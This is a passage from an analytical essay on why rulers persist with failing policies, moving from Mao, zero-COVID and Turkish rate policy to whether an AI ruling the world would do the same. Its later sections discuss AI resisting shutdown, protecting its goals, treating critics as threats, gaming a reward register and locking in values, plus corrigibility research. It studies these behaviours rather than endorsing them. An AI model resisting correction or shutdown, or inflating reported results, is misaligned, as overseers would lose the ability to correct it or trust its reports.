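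Mao soon decided that the retreat had gone far enough. Over the following months Liu, Deng and the economic planner Chen Yun continued it, and some areas let households farm for themselves. In August Mao told the leadership to talk about class struggle every year, every month and every day, and he put a stop to household farming. But he did not bring back the steel drive or the worst grain quotas, so the changes that kept people alive remained in place. Liu died in custody in 1969, during the Cultural Revolution.

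### What the party says about it now

Peng Dehuai sent the leaders a long defence of himself in June 1962, but Mao refused to clear him. By Peng's account, Mao told him privately in September 1965 that perhaps the truth was on his side. Within weeks Mao's allies attacked a play about an honest official whom a Ming emperor had dismissed, and Mao later said that Peng was that official. If Peng reported the remark accurately, Mao was keeping a verdict he doubted. But Mao may only have been polite, since he was persuading Peng to accept a minor post. Peng died in 1974 after years of imprisonment and beatings. The party cleared him in December 1978, two years after Mao's death.

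The Central Committee's 1981 *Resolution on Certain Questions in the History of Our Party* went further, calling the Lushan verdict on Peng and his supporters entirely wrong. It said the campaign against right opportunism had damaged debate inside the party and cut short the correction of the Leap's errors, which is close to what historians think. It blamed Mao and many other leaders for becoming smug and impatient. But it attributed the hardships partly to natural disasters and the Soviet government's cancellation of contracts, gave no death toll, and ranked Mao's achievements well above his mistakes. Deng, who oversaw the drafting, had helped to run the Leap and needed Mao's reputation to support the party's.

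That is still roughly the official position, but the party now says less about it. Its next resolution on history, in 2021, mentions the Leap in one sentence, as a mistake. Peng is an honoured marshal again. Yang Jisheng's history of the famine remains banned on the mainland, and officials condemn unwelcome accounts of the party's past as "historical nihilism". In 2021 the internet regulator opened a hotline for reporting such accounts. Chinese citizens may say that Peng was right, but they have much less freedom to say how many people died because Mao didn't listen to him.

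### Zero-COVID

From early 2020 China's government tried to stamp out every outbreak of COVID-19 with lockdowns, mass testing and closed borders. This was reasonable at first, since there was no vaccine for most of the first year, and it was extremely successful. By the end of 2021 mainland China had reported fewer than 5,000 deaths. The United States had lost about 830,000 people, a rate that would have meant about 3.5 million deaths in China. Even if officials missed many deaths in Wuhan at the start, the policy had saved an enormous number of lives.

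Once vaccines existed, China's zero-COVID policy was useful mainly because it gave the country time to vaccinate people. The Omicron variant, which appeared in November 2021, spread so easily that lockdowns could no longer contain it for long. In early 2022 it killed about 9,000 people in Hong Kong, mostly old people who were not fully vaccinated. On the mainland, only about half of people over 80 had received two doses. In May 2022, Cai and colleagues projected in *Nature Medicine* that letting Omicron spread would kill about 1.55 million people within six months, roughly three quarters of them unvaccinated people over 60.

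This was a strong argument against opening at once, but also for vaccinating the old as fast as possible and then opening on a planned date. Local governments put much more effort into testing and lockdowns, including a two-month lockdown of Shanghai, a city of 25 million, than into vaccination. By late November 2022, only about 40% of people over 80 had received a booster. The case for persisting therefore stopped holding around the spring of 2022, after which each extra month of restrictions did a lot of harm and added little protection.

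It was dangerous for officials to question zero-COVID. On 5 May the Politburo's Standing Committee told the party to fight all words and acts that distorted, doubted or rejected the policy. Five days later the head of the World Health Organization called it unsustainable, and censors removed his remarks from Chinese social media. Later that month the premier, Li Keqiang, told 100,000 officials by video to concentrate on saving the economy, which some observers saw as a challenge to Xi. Torigian thinks nobody knows whether it was, and points out that Xi may have authorised the speech, as Mao had authorised his deputies in 1962.

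In October, Xi defended zero-COVID at the party congress that gave him a third term. On 11 November the government relaxed some rules and told local officials to stop adding restrictions of their own. On 24 November a fire in a locked-down area of Ürümqi killed ten people, and protests spread to several large cities. On 7 December the government ended most lockdowns, mass testing and compulsory quarantine centres.

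China's retreat from zero-Covid began about two weeks before the protests, so they cannot have started it, but they may well have hastened it. Daily infections had already reached a record, and the economy grew by only 3% in 2022 against a target of about 5.5%. The spread of the virus might soon have ended the policy whatever Xi decided.

Hong Xiao and colleagues estimated in *JAMA Network Open* (2023) that there were 1.87 million excess deaths among people aged 30 or over in December and January. They used obituaries from three universities and internet search data, so the range is wide, from 0.71 to 4.43 million. The government reported about 83,000 COVID deaths by early February, but it counted only deaths in hospitals.

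On 16 February 2023 the Standing Committee declared a "decisive victory", called it a miracle in human history and said the party's decisions had been completely correct. Officials attributed the change to the virus becoming milder. Omicron was indeed less dangerous for most people than earlier variants, but that was already true when the government locked down Shanghai in March 2022.

### Turkey's low interest rates

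Erdoğan, unlike Mao or Xi, had to win elections against real opponents. He had long said that high interest rates cause inflation, partly because firms pass on the cost of borrowing in their prices. That effect exists, but most economists think it is much smaller than the opposite effect. When rates are well below inflation, people borrow and spend, or move their savings into dollars. The currency then falls and imports cost more.

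Erdoğan dismissed three central bank governors between July 2019 and March 2021. The third, Naci Ağbal, lost his job two days after raising the main interest rate to 19%. His successor, Şahap Kavcıoğlu, began cutting the rate that September. In January 2022, after the statistics agency reported inflation of 36%, Erdoğan replaced its head.

| Date | Central bank's main rate | Annual inflation |
|---|---|---|
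| March 2021 | 19% | 16.2% |
| December 2021 | 14% | 36.1% |
| October 2022 | 10.5% | 85.5% |
| May 2023, the election | 8.5% | 39.6% |
| December 2023 | 42.5% | 64.8% |
| May 2024 | 50% | 75.5% |
| December 2024 | 47.5% | 44.4% |

Savings that earned 10.5% while prices rose by 85.5% would have lost about 40% of their purchasing power in a year, since 1.105/1.855 is about 0.6.

As with Stalin's harvests, the figures in this table were not enough on their own to show whether the doctrine was right. A believer could cite them as support, because inflation halved between October 2022 and May 2023 while the bank was still cutting rates, and rose again after it started raising them. But inflation first fell largely because the currency crash of late 2021 had dropped out of the annual comparison and the central bank was spending its reserves to hold up the lira. The later rise followed a new fall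 in the lira and tax increases, both after the election.

Erdoğan won the run-off on 28 May 2023 with 52% of the vote. Within a week he appointed a new finance minister, Mehmet Şimşek, a former investment banker who said Turkey had no choice but to return to rational policies. On 22 June the central bank, under another new governor, raised its rate from 8.5% to 15%. Erdoğan told reporters his own opinion had not changed but that he had accepted his minister's plan. He didn't publicly blame anyone, and the previous governor, Kavcıoğlu, became head of the banking regulator.

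The central bank's net reserves fell below zero around the time of the vote, so the policy was probably near its end. The election seems to have delayed the reversal, because raising rates would have hurt borrowers just before Erdoğan faced voters. He didn't always put elections first, though. The bank raised its rate to 50% ten days before the local elections of March 2024, which his party lost.

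### The three reversals compared

| | Great Leap Forward | Zero-COVID | Low interest rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| What forced the change | Two falling harvests, grain running out in the cities, reports of mass death | A variant that lockdowns could not contain, a weak economy, protests | Exhausted reserves, once the election was over |
| Whom the leaders blamed | Local officials, class enemies, the weather and later the Soviet Union | Local officials who had gone too far | Nobody |
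| How they described it | A correct line with mistakes in practice | A decisive victory | Confidence in a new minister |
| The author's position | Party chairman until his death | Still in power | Still in power |

Each policy ran into something the ruler could not command, whether grain, a virus or foreign currency. Critics' arguments seem to have mattered much less. Each ruler also had a way to explain the change without taking the blame. But these cases cannot show how often rulers reverse, because the table includes only those who did. They also do not show whether a new ruler would have changed course sooner.

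### Managers who inherit bad loans

Banks offer better evidence on that point, because there are many of them and they change managers often. A banker who admits that a loan has gone bad has to record a loss, and the banker who approved the loan has the most to explain. *Escalation at the credit window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) followed 132 California banks over nine years. Turnover among senior managers predicted both how much the banks set aside for loan losses and how much bad debt they wrote off. Provisions and write-offs did not predict turnover, so the link is not simply the result of banks replacing managers who admitted to bad loans. Some outside event, such as a change in strategy by the owners, could still have caused both the turnover and the recognition of losses.

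*The Role of Bank CEOs In Zombie Lending During A Crisis* (Tantri, 2024) avoids most of that problem. The heads of India's state-controlled banks must retire at 60, and 11 of the 27 banks changed heads during the global financial crisis solely because of this rule. In August 2008 the central bank had allowed banks to ease the terms of troubled loans without recording losses. Heads already in office could use this to protect their results until they left, but a new head would probably still be there when the loans failed.

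Banks with a new head were 28.9% less likely to lend to firms whose earnings had not covered their interest payments even before the crisis, and 29.6% less likely to ease the terms of such firms' existing loans. The first figure represents a fall of only 1.1 percentage points per quarter, because such loans were uncommon. Auditors later sent in by the central bank found that banks where the old heads had stayed had understated their expected losses by more than banks with new heads.

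New bank heads behaved like old ones in normal times, and also in a crisis if their bank was short of capital, since admitting the losses could have threatened its survival. A new ruler in a weak position may likewise keep quiet about a failure he inherited. Tantri attributes the old heads' behaviour to their careers rather than their pride, and found that good accounts helped them get jobs after retirement. The central bank kept the lenient rule for seven years and dropped it after its own leadership and the government's had changed.

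Newcomers do not always report losses honestly either. Sarkar, Subramanian and Tantri found in *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks*, an earlier study of the same kind of bank, that new heads increased provisions and cut lending, and that share prices then fell. They thought the new heads were protecting themselves, and that hidden bad loans could not explain the results. Other newcomers take a "big bath", recording large losses at once so that the predecessor gets the blame and later years look better. Enomoto and Fukaya (2023) review studies from Germany and Taiwan that found this in *Top Executive Turnover and Loan Loss Provisions*. In their own data on Japanese regional banks, new heads who came from outside or replaced someone forced out instead cut provisions in their second year, which raised reported earnings. A successor who exposes his predecessor's failures may be exaggerating them,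 and may also be hiding his own.

A new person also helps less if he already likes the old policy, since Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2008), in *Preference-based escalation*, traced the effect of responsibility to people's preferences. *Vicarious entrapment* adds that people can easily be led to defend a stranger's decision. In one experiment, 33 economics students first wrote about working either with others or alone. Those who had written about working with others then put more money into a failing division somebody else had chosen, although they had presumably learned to ignore sunk costs. The samples were tiny. The recommendation to bring in real outsiders is still sensible, but dictators rarely choose outsiders as heirs.

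### Rules set in advance

If the decision-maker stays, others can try to change how he decides. In *DEESCALATION STRATEGIES*, Simonson and Staw (1992) compared several ways to do this. The most effective were making failure less threatening, setting minimum targets in advance that would force a change of policy if missed, and judging people by how they decided rather than by the results.

A ruler might find it easier to abandon a failing policy if he decides in advance which results would make him stop. Past spending can inflate people's estimates of success, as it did in Arkes and Blumer's questionnaire, so a ruler who waits until the results arrive may be more optimistic than he was before the additional spending.

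Boulding, Guha and Staelin found something similar in *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?* (2017) when they described projects from the start as *real options*, investments that the owner can expand or abandon as he learns more. People who had made the first decision on this basis took later bad news more seriously and escalated less. In that setting, keeping the same person worked better than bringing in a new one, the opposite of the usual advice.

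Judging people by how they make decisions, rather than by the results, has done worse in tests. Researchers later repeated Simonson and Staw's experiment on this as closely as they could, then ran it again with more participants and a stronger version of the treatment. They found no effect either time.

Some safeguards backfire because people see them coming. In *Banking on commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002), bank officers kept weak borrowers' ratings too high to avoid closer monitoring. In an accounting experiment, subordinates who knew that a new superior would review their project later expected tougher treatment, so they understated its cost even more to get it approved. The new superiors were more sceptical about overruns, but total overruns rose. Under a dictator, an official who knows that a bad report will bring inspectors has at least as much reason to send a good one.

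### When nobody can remove the ruler

Most of these measures work only if someone has power over the decision-maker. Indian bank heads retire at 60 because the government makes them. China's constitution had limited the president to two terms since 1982, but in 2018 the legislature, which has never defied the party leadership on such a matter, removed the limit so that Xi could stay.

Letting someone else decide whether to continue a policy has the same weakness. Turkey's central bank was supposed to set rates independently, but Erdoğan replaced its governors until one did what he wanted. Delegating to Şimşek in 2023 worked better, but the arrangement lasts only as long as Erdoğan allows it. Mao delegated much of the recovery to Liu and Deng in 1962, then took back control of farm policy within months.

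Targets set in advance are useful only if someone dares to say that the policy has missed them. In August 1959 Mao cut the Great Leap Forward's targets while attacking the people who had called them too high. Such a ruler also has no superior to judge him by how he reached his decision. He could judge his own officials that way, and should want to, since he depends on their reports. But they would have to trust him not to abandon that standard after a bad report, as Peng Dehuai trusted Mao when he wrote his letter.

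Making failure less threatening is the measure most likely to survive under authoritarian rule, because the ruler can do it himself. If he controls the newspapers, he can say that he won, that the people learned a lesson, or that local officials went too far. Colleagues who want him to stop may do better to offer him such a story than to prove him wrong. Peng tried this in his letter by praising Mao's policies, but Mao did not accept the story. Such a story also leaves the doctrine intact, so the ruler may bring the policy back or punish anyone who draws the obvious conclusion.

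A ruler can also permit a trial of a different policy, and the results might persuade him without anyone having to contradict him. In 1961 Mao let Anhui, one of the provinces worst hit by the famine, experiment with giving plots to individual households. By the end of the year most of its production teams had adopted the system, and officials reported better harvests. Mao still ended it in 1962. Villages in Anhui began dividing up their land again in 1978, two years after he died.

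## Asking which causes would carry over to a single AI in control of the world

Household farming returned to Anhui only after Mao died. An AI in control of the world might never die, and nobody might be able to replace it. Whether it would persist with a failing policy depends on which causes of persistence are specific to humans and their rivalries, and which could affect any agent with a goal. No such AI exists, so the arguments are theoretical, and much of the theory describes highly idealized agents that no real machine closely resembles.

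### What counts as a singleton

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term *singleton* for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) describes it as able, among other things, to prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and to control major features of its territory, such as taxation. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a machine so much more capable than people that nobody could thwart it. Mao was never close to being one, because he had to worry about the Soviet Union.

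A dictator who used AI to enforce his orders worldwide would differ a great deal from an AI that ruled. He would still have his pride, his doctrine and his memories of the losses the policy had caused, but he would no longer depend on other people. Some of Mao's officials probably refused to join in the violence, but AI enforcers might not refuse. The insiders who can remove an autocrat by acting together would also lose most of their power. However, the dictator could get accurate grain figures if he wanted them, because machines could weigh the harvest in place of officials who feared being labelled rightists.

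An AI that ruled on its own account need not have any of a human ruler's motives. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, notes that an artificial mind need not care at all about reputation or loyalty to a group. An earlier essay of his warns against assuming that a singleton would be rigid or unimaginative like a large human bureaucracy, although some might be.

| Cause of persistence | Dictator with AI enforcers | AI that rules |
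|---|---|---|
| Self-justification | Remains | Only if design or training gave it a wish to have been right |
| Reluctance to accept a certain loss | Remains | Only if it still counts past spending when it compares outcomes |
| Fear of losing office | Mostly disappears | Mostly disappears, unless people can withdraw their consent |
| Doctrine that explains failure away | Remains | Possible if it treats the policy's correctness as settled |
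| Subordinates who hide bad news | Depends on what he rewards | Returns if it relies on frightened people, or on other AIs trained to please it |
| Forgotten reasons for the policy | Remains | Avoidable, since it could store them |

Bostrom compares singletons with states and bureaucracies. The other comparisons in the table are inferences from the evidence about rulers, not findings about AI.

### Rivals, subjects and copies

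Reversing a failing policy harms a ruler mainly through how other people react, and a single AI in control of the world would have no rival strong enough to exploit an admission of failure. It would also have no reason to "gamble for resurrection", which means persisting with a risky policy in the hope that success will keep it in power, because backing down would not threaten its control.

But Bostrom allows that a singleton's inhabitants or their representatives might decide its goals, so a singleton can still have an electorate. Those voters might prefer persistence, as the Americans in Umphres's experiments did. If the AI needed their approval, it might finish a useless project to keep their support.

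The AI may also consist of many copies. Bostrom notes that software agents could duplicate themselves and swap memories. Suppose a million copies each run a district, and their plans for moving grain depend on one another. A copy that changes policy alone will disrupt its neighbours' deliveries, so it may keep to a plan it thinks is wrong until it knows the others will switch. Officials who privately doubt a policy face a similar problem. The copies could solve it more easily by sharing their evidence and agreeing on a date to switch, as long as none has a reason to hide its doubts.

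Mao's colleagues were frightened, but at least one of them still disagreed with him. Identical copies of an AI given the same evidence will make the same mistakes, so a million of them in agreement may provide little more reassurance than one.

Reversal could be hardest in a singleton with no ruler. Bostrom describes one that arises from a moral code whose followers favor one another, until everyone else finds it worthwhile to join. If the code contained a harmful rule, the first people to abandon it would lose this preferential treatment, even if everyone privately wanted the rule gone.

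### What a stake in consistency could mean

An AI might "value consistency" in several senses, and some of them give it no reason to persist with anything. The most technical sense is having consistent preferences, which is how the AI researcher Steve Omohundro uses the word in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He gives the example of an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. It will drive in circles, wasting energy without ever becoming better off by its own standards. An agent can avoid this and still change its farm policy every week, as long as it ranks the results in a stable order.

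Consistency can also mean keeping one's word. An agent that nobody trusts will miss out on good bargains, so Bostrom suggests that an agent might make honouring its earlier commitments a final goal, something it values for its own sake, and let others verify this.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a hypothetical AI that changes its own goals. At first it cares only about making paperclips, and its programmers can still switch it off. It knows they would not believe a promise to treat them well, so it rewrites its goals to give their wishes equal weight with paperclips. Later it adds a strong aversion to giving in to blackmail. When it becomes powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to do so.

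In the story this is lucky for humanity, but the same process could preserve a harmful trait. An AI that had made itself stubborn to deter its rivals would still be stubborn after defeating them. A singleton may have had rivals while its goals were taking shape, so its lack of rivals now is less reassuring than it first appears. Miller and colleagues do not discuss failing policies, so this extension of their argument is an inference.

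The sense of consistency closest to escalation is a reluctance to abandon whatever one has invested in. Suppose that reversing a policy costs an AI 10 and persisting costs 30, but that it also counts a tenth of its past investment as a cost of being inconsistent. After investing 100, it compares

10 + 0.1 × 100 = 20

with the 30 that persisting costs, so it reverses. After investing 300, reversing costs

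10 + 0.1 × 300 = 40

and it persists. The policy's prospects are identical in the two cases. The dividing line is an investment of 200, so if the AI invests 50 a year, it will act on bad news in the third year and ignore the same news in the fifth. If the 30 it spends on persisting counts as further investment, reversing will cost 43 the next time it considers the question.

A designer could prevent this by capping the penalty for inconsistency at, say, 15, because the AI would then never lose more than 25 by reversing. Without a cap, the AI is worse off in one respect than the ruler in Eyster, Li and Ridout's model, who also wants to have been right. That ruler can stop if he finds a flattering reason to, but the AI's penalty is fixed, so finding an excuse wouldn't reduce it.

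The AI in this example makes no mistake by its own standards, because it values consistency enough to give up 20 more than it needed to. But people who had asked it only for grain would see a clear case of escalation of commitment.

### Protecting ends and changing means

Omohundro argues that almost any sufficiently powerful AI would tend towards *goal preservation*, meaning it would try to keep its final goals from being changed, because changing them would make it worse at achieving the ones it has now. He gives the example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist persuaded it to adopt the goal of burning them, it would go on to destroy the books it now loves.

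Bostrom applies the argument only to final goals and says that an intelligent agent will routinely revise its subgoals as it learns. The argument therefore does not imply that such an agent would cling to its policies. An AI whose final goal was to feed people would protect that goal because doing so would help feed people, and for the same reason it would close communal canteens that left them hungry.

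An AI can go wrong when it treats a means as an end. Omohundro describes a chess-playing robot with an internal register that counts its victories. If its designers tell it to make the number in the register as large as possible, it can stop playing chess and just increase the number. A government AI rewarded for reported harvests would have the same flaw, and it might act roughly as officials did in 1958 when they invented record yields. It would then protect the goal of high reported harvests as firmly as it would have protected the goal of high actual harvests.

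An AI might also mistake a means for one of its goals. Omohundro expects early systems to have goals buried in complicated code, and to try to work out what those goals are. An AI that had spent years building communes to grow more grain could wrongly conclude that the communes themselves were its goal. It is also hard to say how far Mao saw communes as a way to grow more grain and how far he wanted them for their own sake, although on 23 July 1959 he was willing to let badly run ones collapse.

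### Holding to a plan after bad news

Decision theory offers some good reasons to stick to a plan after bad news. The simplest is *precommitment*, binding oneself in advance so that others will act differently. Omohundro describes an agent that adds to its goals a desire to retaliate against anyone who harms it, even if retaliating leaves it worse off, and then reveals this goal to possible attackers. If someone attacks anyway, retaliating serves only the added goal, but the agent's known readiness to retaliate may have prevented many other attacks.

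*Updateless decision theory* generalises this idea. An updateless agent chooses the plan that looks best from the standpoint of its original beliefs, then carries it out whatever it learns. In the standard example, someone who can predict your behaviour tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks you for $100. If it lands tails, he gives you $1,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a plan to pay is worth

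0.5 × 1,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $450

and a plan to refuse is worth nothing. After heads, paying gains you nothing, but an updateless agent pays.

Following the best plan made in advance rarely justifies a ruler in pressing on regardless, because that plan can include an instruction to stop if things go badly. In the comments on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, a LessWrong post by Martín Soto, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky denies that updatelessness means refusing to learn. He describes learning as reacting to new information in the way your past self would have wanted. A sensible plan of this kind for the Great Leap Forward, made in early 1958, would have required officials to take less grain if people began to starve.

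Paying in the coin example makes sense only because the reward after tails depends on what you would do after heads. Predictions about a ruler's resolve can likewise change how people behave, but not the weather or soil. If villagers expect the state to give up whenever they hide grain, more of them will hide it. So a singleton that relied on human labour would have some reason to be known for not yielding. That is a reason to hold firm against resistance, not to keep a bad policy, but a missed quota looks much the same whether villagers are hiding grain or the policy is failing.

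Soto objects that the agent must decide in advance how much its actions will depend on what it later learns. Using more of that information lets it respond better, but sometimes lets others exploit the agent. He argues that no rule can set the right balance for every agent, because that balance depends on the agent's initial beliefs. An agent that starts with bad beliefs may commit itself to a bad plan.

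William MacAskill's "Bomb" puzzle illustrates the harm that sticking to an earlier plan can do. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* tells a version in which you are alone at the end of the universe and must take one of two boxes. The right-hand box will cover your room in glitter, and the left-hand box contains either nothing or a bomb that will burn you slowly to death. In MacAskill's original, an extremely reliable predictor, now dead, put a bomb in the left-hand box only if it expected you to take the right-hand one, and you learn from a note that it did. Someone planning in advance would have committed to taking the left-hand box, because the predictor would then almost certainly have left it empty, but following that plan now means burning to death to avoid some glitter.

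The *Reframing* essay suggests treating such cases as a question of cooperating with your past self, separate from ordinary decision theory. This seems helpful because people can then ask how much they owe their past selves. They might reasonably owe them $100, but not their own lives, let alone other people's.

A single AI in control of the world, or singleton, would usually have less to gain from commitment than an ordinary agent, because the gains come from how others respond and it has no equals. Outdated beliefs would harm it just as much. It might still keep some commitments. Bostrom, for example, mentions a singleton that has bound itself not to develop a certain technology and refrains even when the technology would be convenient.

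### Trusting a later self or an earlier one

An agent that trusts its own judgement may have to choose between its judgement now and its judgement at another time. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984 that people should defer to their later selves. His *reflection principle* can be written

P(*A*, given that my probability for *A* tomorrow will be *x*) = *x*

Suppose that a ruler is 70% confident in his policy and expects a report tomorrow that has a two-thirds chance of raising his confidence to 90% and a one-third chance of lowering it to 30%. His current confidence equals the average of the two possible results, weighted by their likelihood, since 2/3 × 90% + 1/3 × 30% = 70%. If he expected the report to leave him at 50% on average, then under the principle he should already be at 50%.

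The principle has exceptions. Most of the critics' examples that van Fraassen (1995) responds to resemble the story of Ulysses, who knew that the sirens' song would disturb his judgement and had his crew tie him to the mast. Briggs, in *Distorted Reflection*, describes the principle as treating your future selves as experts and says it faces many apparent counterexamples. Spohn (2023) agrees that it holds only under restrictions, and adds a backward-looking principle for forgetting and other changes for the worse.

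Deferring to an earlier self can be sensible, as it is for Baliga and Ely's forgetful investor. An AI that had deleted its calculations to save storage might likewise rely on the result it had saved. But it could usually keep the calculations, and an old conclusion can't reflect later evidence.

The Ulysses exception is easy to abuse. A ruler can decide in advance that any future doubt will be weakness, and an AI that fears interference can treat any change in its views as a sign of tampering. The AI in Miller and colleagues' story takes a similar precaution, using considerable computing power to search itself for a hidden mechanism that would restore its old goals. That is reasonable in the story, but an AI that went further and blocked every change of mind could not correct itself.

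*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives the most detailed mathematical account of self-trust. It describes a reasoner that is uncertain about mathematics because it hasn't had time to work everything out. The reasoner's probabilities act as prices in a market, so a claim it considers 50% likely trades at 50 cents and pays $1 if true. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy and limited risk can make unlimited profits from it. A longer paper by the same researchers, *Logical Induction* (2016), shows that such a reasoner never expects its estimates to rise or fall on average, so it satisfies something close to reflection.

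This alone would not amount to trust. Suppose an agent is 50% sure of a claim and expects its later self to discover the truth and then believe the exact opposite. It still expects its later belief to average 50%, although it thinks its later self will be wrong every time. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a stronger result that rules this out. Roughly, if a logical inductor is told that it will later give a claim a probability above *p*, it will now give the claim a probability of at least about *p*.

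The result needs a qualification, because the reasoner can't always defer to its later self's exact probabilities. For example, if it learns that its later self gives the claim "my later self will consider this claim less than 50% likely" a probability above 50%, it knows that the claim is false. The theorem avoids this problem by giving the present self slightly imprecise information about the later probabilities. It also holds only in the long run, and the researchers say that their reasoner is inefficient and does not make decisions. They have shown that trusting a better-informed later self is mathematically coherent, but this is far from showing that a powerful AI would do it.

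### Whether to look

An agent that defers to its better-informed later self has reason to become better informed. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, under standard assumptions, a coherent agent always prefers to collect free evidence before deciding. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) traces the idea to a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey. The pilot described in the first section was worth running for the same reason, since its result could change the decision.

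Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* argues that Good's theorem may be false, and that the correct advice is to make your act depend on the answer to a question. Learning the answer before acting is rational only when it is a way of doing that. A ruler who collects harvest reports but takes the same quota whatever they contain has not followed this advice.

Bostrom lists two assumptions behind the theorem that often fail in practice. Agents may value knowledge or ignorance for its own sake, and others may be able to see what they know. The second fairly describes Mao's difficulty. He could have learned more about the famine with little harm to himself, but he feared what would happen if the newspapers printed every error. An AI with its own instruments could find out privately how much grain each village had. It would have less reason than Mao to silence people to keep bad news from spreading,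 at least if it did not depend on public support.

### What an agent can prove about itself

An AI that tried to prove its reasoning sound, instead of simply trusting it, would face a strict limit. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that a consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove, as a general rule, that whatever it proves is true.

Suppose an AI could prove that if it ever proves the statement "the policy is safe," then the policy is safe. Let *L* be the sentence "If *L* is provable, then the policy is safe."

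1. If *L* were provable, the AI could also prove that *L* was provable. Putting the two together, it could prove the policy safe.
2. By the AI's rule, the policy would then be safe.
3. So the AI has proved that if *L* is provable, the policy is safe. But that is *L* itself, so *L* is provable.
4. By step 1, the AI can now prove the policy safe.

It has done this without examining the policy. An AI with a general rule of this kind could use the same steps to prove that 0 = 1. Garrabrant and colleagues note that an earlier theorem by Kurt Gödel already rules out this special case, where the statement is a contradiction.

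In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a problem for an AI that will build a successor only after proving it safe. The AI could try to argue that its successor will act only on what it has proved, and that whatever the successor proves is true. Löb's theorem blocks the second step if both use the same proof system. The AI can approve a successor with a weaker proof system, but then each generation's system has to be weaker than the last.

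An AI that insisted on proof might therefore keep its present way of reasoning just because it could not prove an equally powerful replacement sound. No human ruler has this kind of rigidity. An AI could avoid it by accepting strong evidence, as people do, and logical inductors come to trust their own reasoning without proving it sound. Löb's theorem also gives no reason to prefer an earlier self to a later one, since it limits what an agent can prove about either.

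### Would a very capable agent correct itself?

Omohundro makes the strongest case that an AI would rid itself of irrational habits. Competition and natural selection act only against the habits that somebody is currently exploiting. An AI that could rewrite itself would look for every weakness, including those nobody had exploited yet, and would have reason to remove them all unless the effort outweighed the benefit. An AI in control of the world would have this reason even without rivals, because a failed harvest would waste its resources whether or not anyone else profited.

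Past spending can inflate an estimate of success, as it did in Arkes and Blumer's questionnaire. An AI could check itself for this bias in a way no ruler has been able to, by giving the same evidence to a copy that did not know what the policy had cost and comparing the two estimates. Omohundro is probably right about plain errors of calculation.

Bostrom is more doubtful that an agent would correct all its inconsistencies. A clever bookmaker can exploit an agent with incoherent beliefs by offering it bets that it is sure to lose, but an agent that expects to meet no such bookmaker may lose little by keeping those beliefs. This is a good point about harmless inconsistencies, and a singleton would meet very few agents that could exploit them. It doesn't apply to escalation, which wastes resources even when nobody exploits it.

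A better reply is that self-improvement corrects an AI's errors but doesn't change its preferences. Developers often train AI systems on human writing and human approval, and people often approve of persistence, as Dorison and colleagues found. An AI trained on such judgements could come to value persistence for its own sake. When it later examined itself, it would treat persistence as one of its goals rather than as a bias to correct, and goal preservation would give it a reason to keep it. Omohundro and Bostrom don't discuss this, but it follows from their arguments if training can produce such a preference.

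Evidence also can't correct a goal that was wrong from the start. Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goal might be. Suppose that designers wanted an AI to keep people well fed but gave it the goal of maximising the weight of grain in state granaries. Reports of famine would then have no bearing on whether it was meeting that goal. It could understand that its designers had meant something else and have no reason to care. From outside it would look like Mao in the autumn of 1959, but better information would not help, because its behaviour would not come from a mistaken belief.

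Such an AI might also treat its critics as threats. Omohundro expects even a chess robot to resist being switched off, since it can't play chess once it is off. Bostrom says many agents would have reason to eliminate potential threats to themselves and their goals. In principle an AI should welcome someone who shows that its methods are failing and resist only those who want to change its goals, but the person who reports a failure may also be a threat, because anyone who believes a policy is killing people has good reason to try to stop the AI as well as report the deaths. Mao took Peng for a challenger even though Peng wanted only a change of policy.

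The comparison with Peng is an inference, and it may overstate the danger from an AI whose control is completely secure. A critic who cannot succeed is no threat, so the AI could let him talk. The worst time for critics might be just before an AI gained control of the world, when they could still stop it.

### Errors that last

In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI would make it possible to preserve detailed values for an extremely long time. Human institutions drift because people misremember instructions, reinterpret them and die. An AI could store its values digitally, repair damage with error correction, and keep copies in many places. Institutions built on such systems might pursue the same values for millions of years or more, unless a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action interrupted them.

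Like goal preservation, this argument is mainly about ends. An institution with locked-in values can still change its policies constantly, and if it pursues those values competently, it should abandon any policy that fails to serve them. A policy becomes locked in only if the institution's designers store it among the values, or if the values include a strong preference for consistency. Error correction would then preserve a mistaken policy along with the values.

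Later writing on lock-in directly compares AI with human rulers, giving as examples North Korea under the Kim family and an autonomous system that pursues a goal and prevents anyone from interfering. North Korea shows how long a regime can survive by tightly controlling its people, but it has already had to replace its ruler twice. An AI ruler would never need an heir, and succession has been one of the more reliable ways for a dictatorship to change course.

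Bostrom also points out that a bad singleton would have no other societies to correct it. A state with a ruinous economic system may fall behind its competitors or be invaded, some of its people may leave, and better technology may reach it from abroad. More successful societies can also inspire its people to demand reform. Bostrom is writing about states in general, but his point fits the history of collective farming. Andrew Cairns could see what was wrong in the Kuban because a German-run farm lay across the road from a Soviet one.

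Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately maintain a variety of societies to reduce this risk. An AI that did so could compare its own policies with theirs. It would also have to leave those societies alone when they did better than the rest, as Mao failed to do with Anhui's villages when they reported good harvests in 1961.

### Correction from outside

If an AI might not correct itself, people would want to be able to correct it. Researchers call an AI *corrigible* if it cooperates when its creators try to change it or shut it down, even though most goals would give it reasons to resist. In a 2015 paper, Nate Soares and colleagues examined a proposal to compensate an AI for being shut down, so that it would have nothing to gain from preventing or causing a shutdown. They found that such an AI would also have no reason to keep its off switch working.

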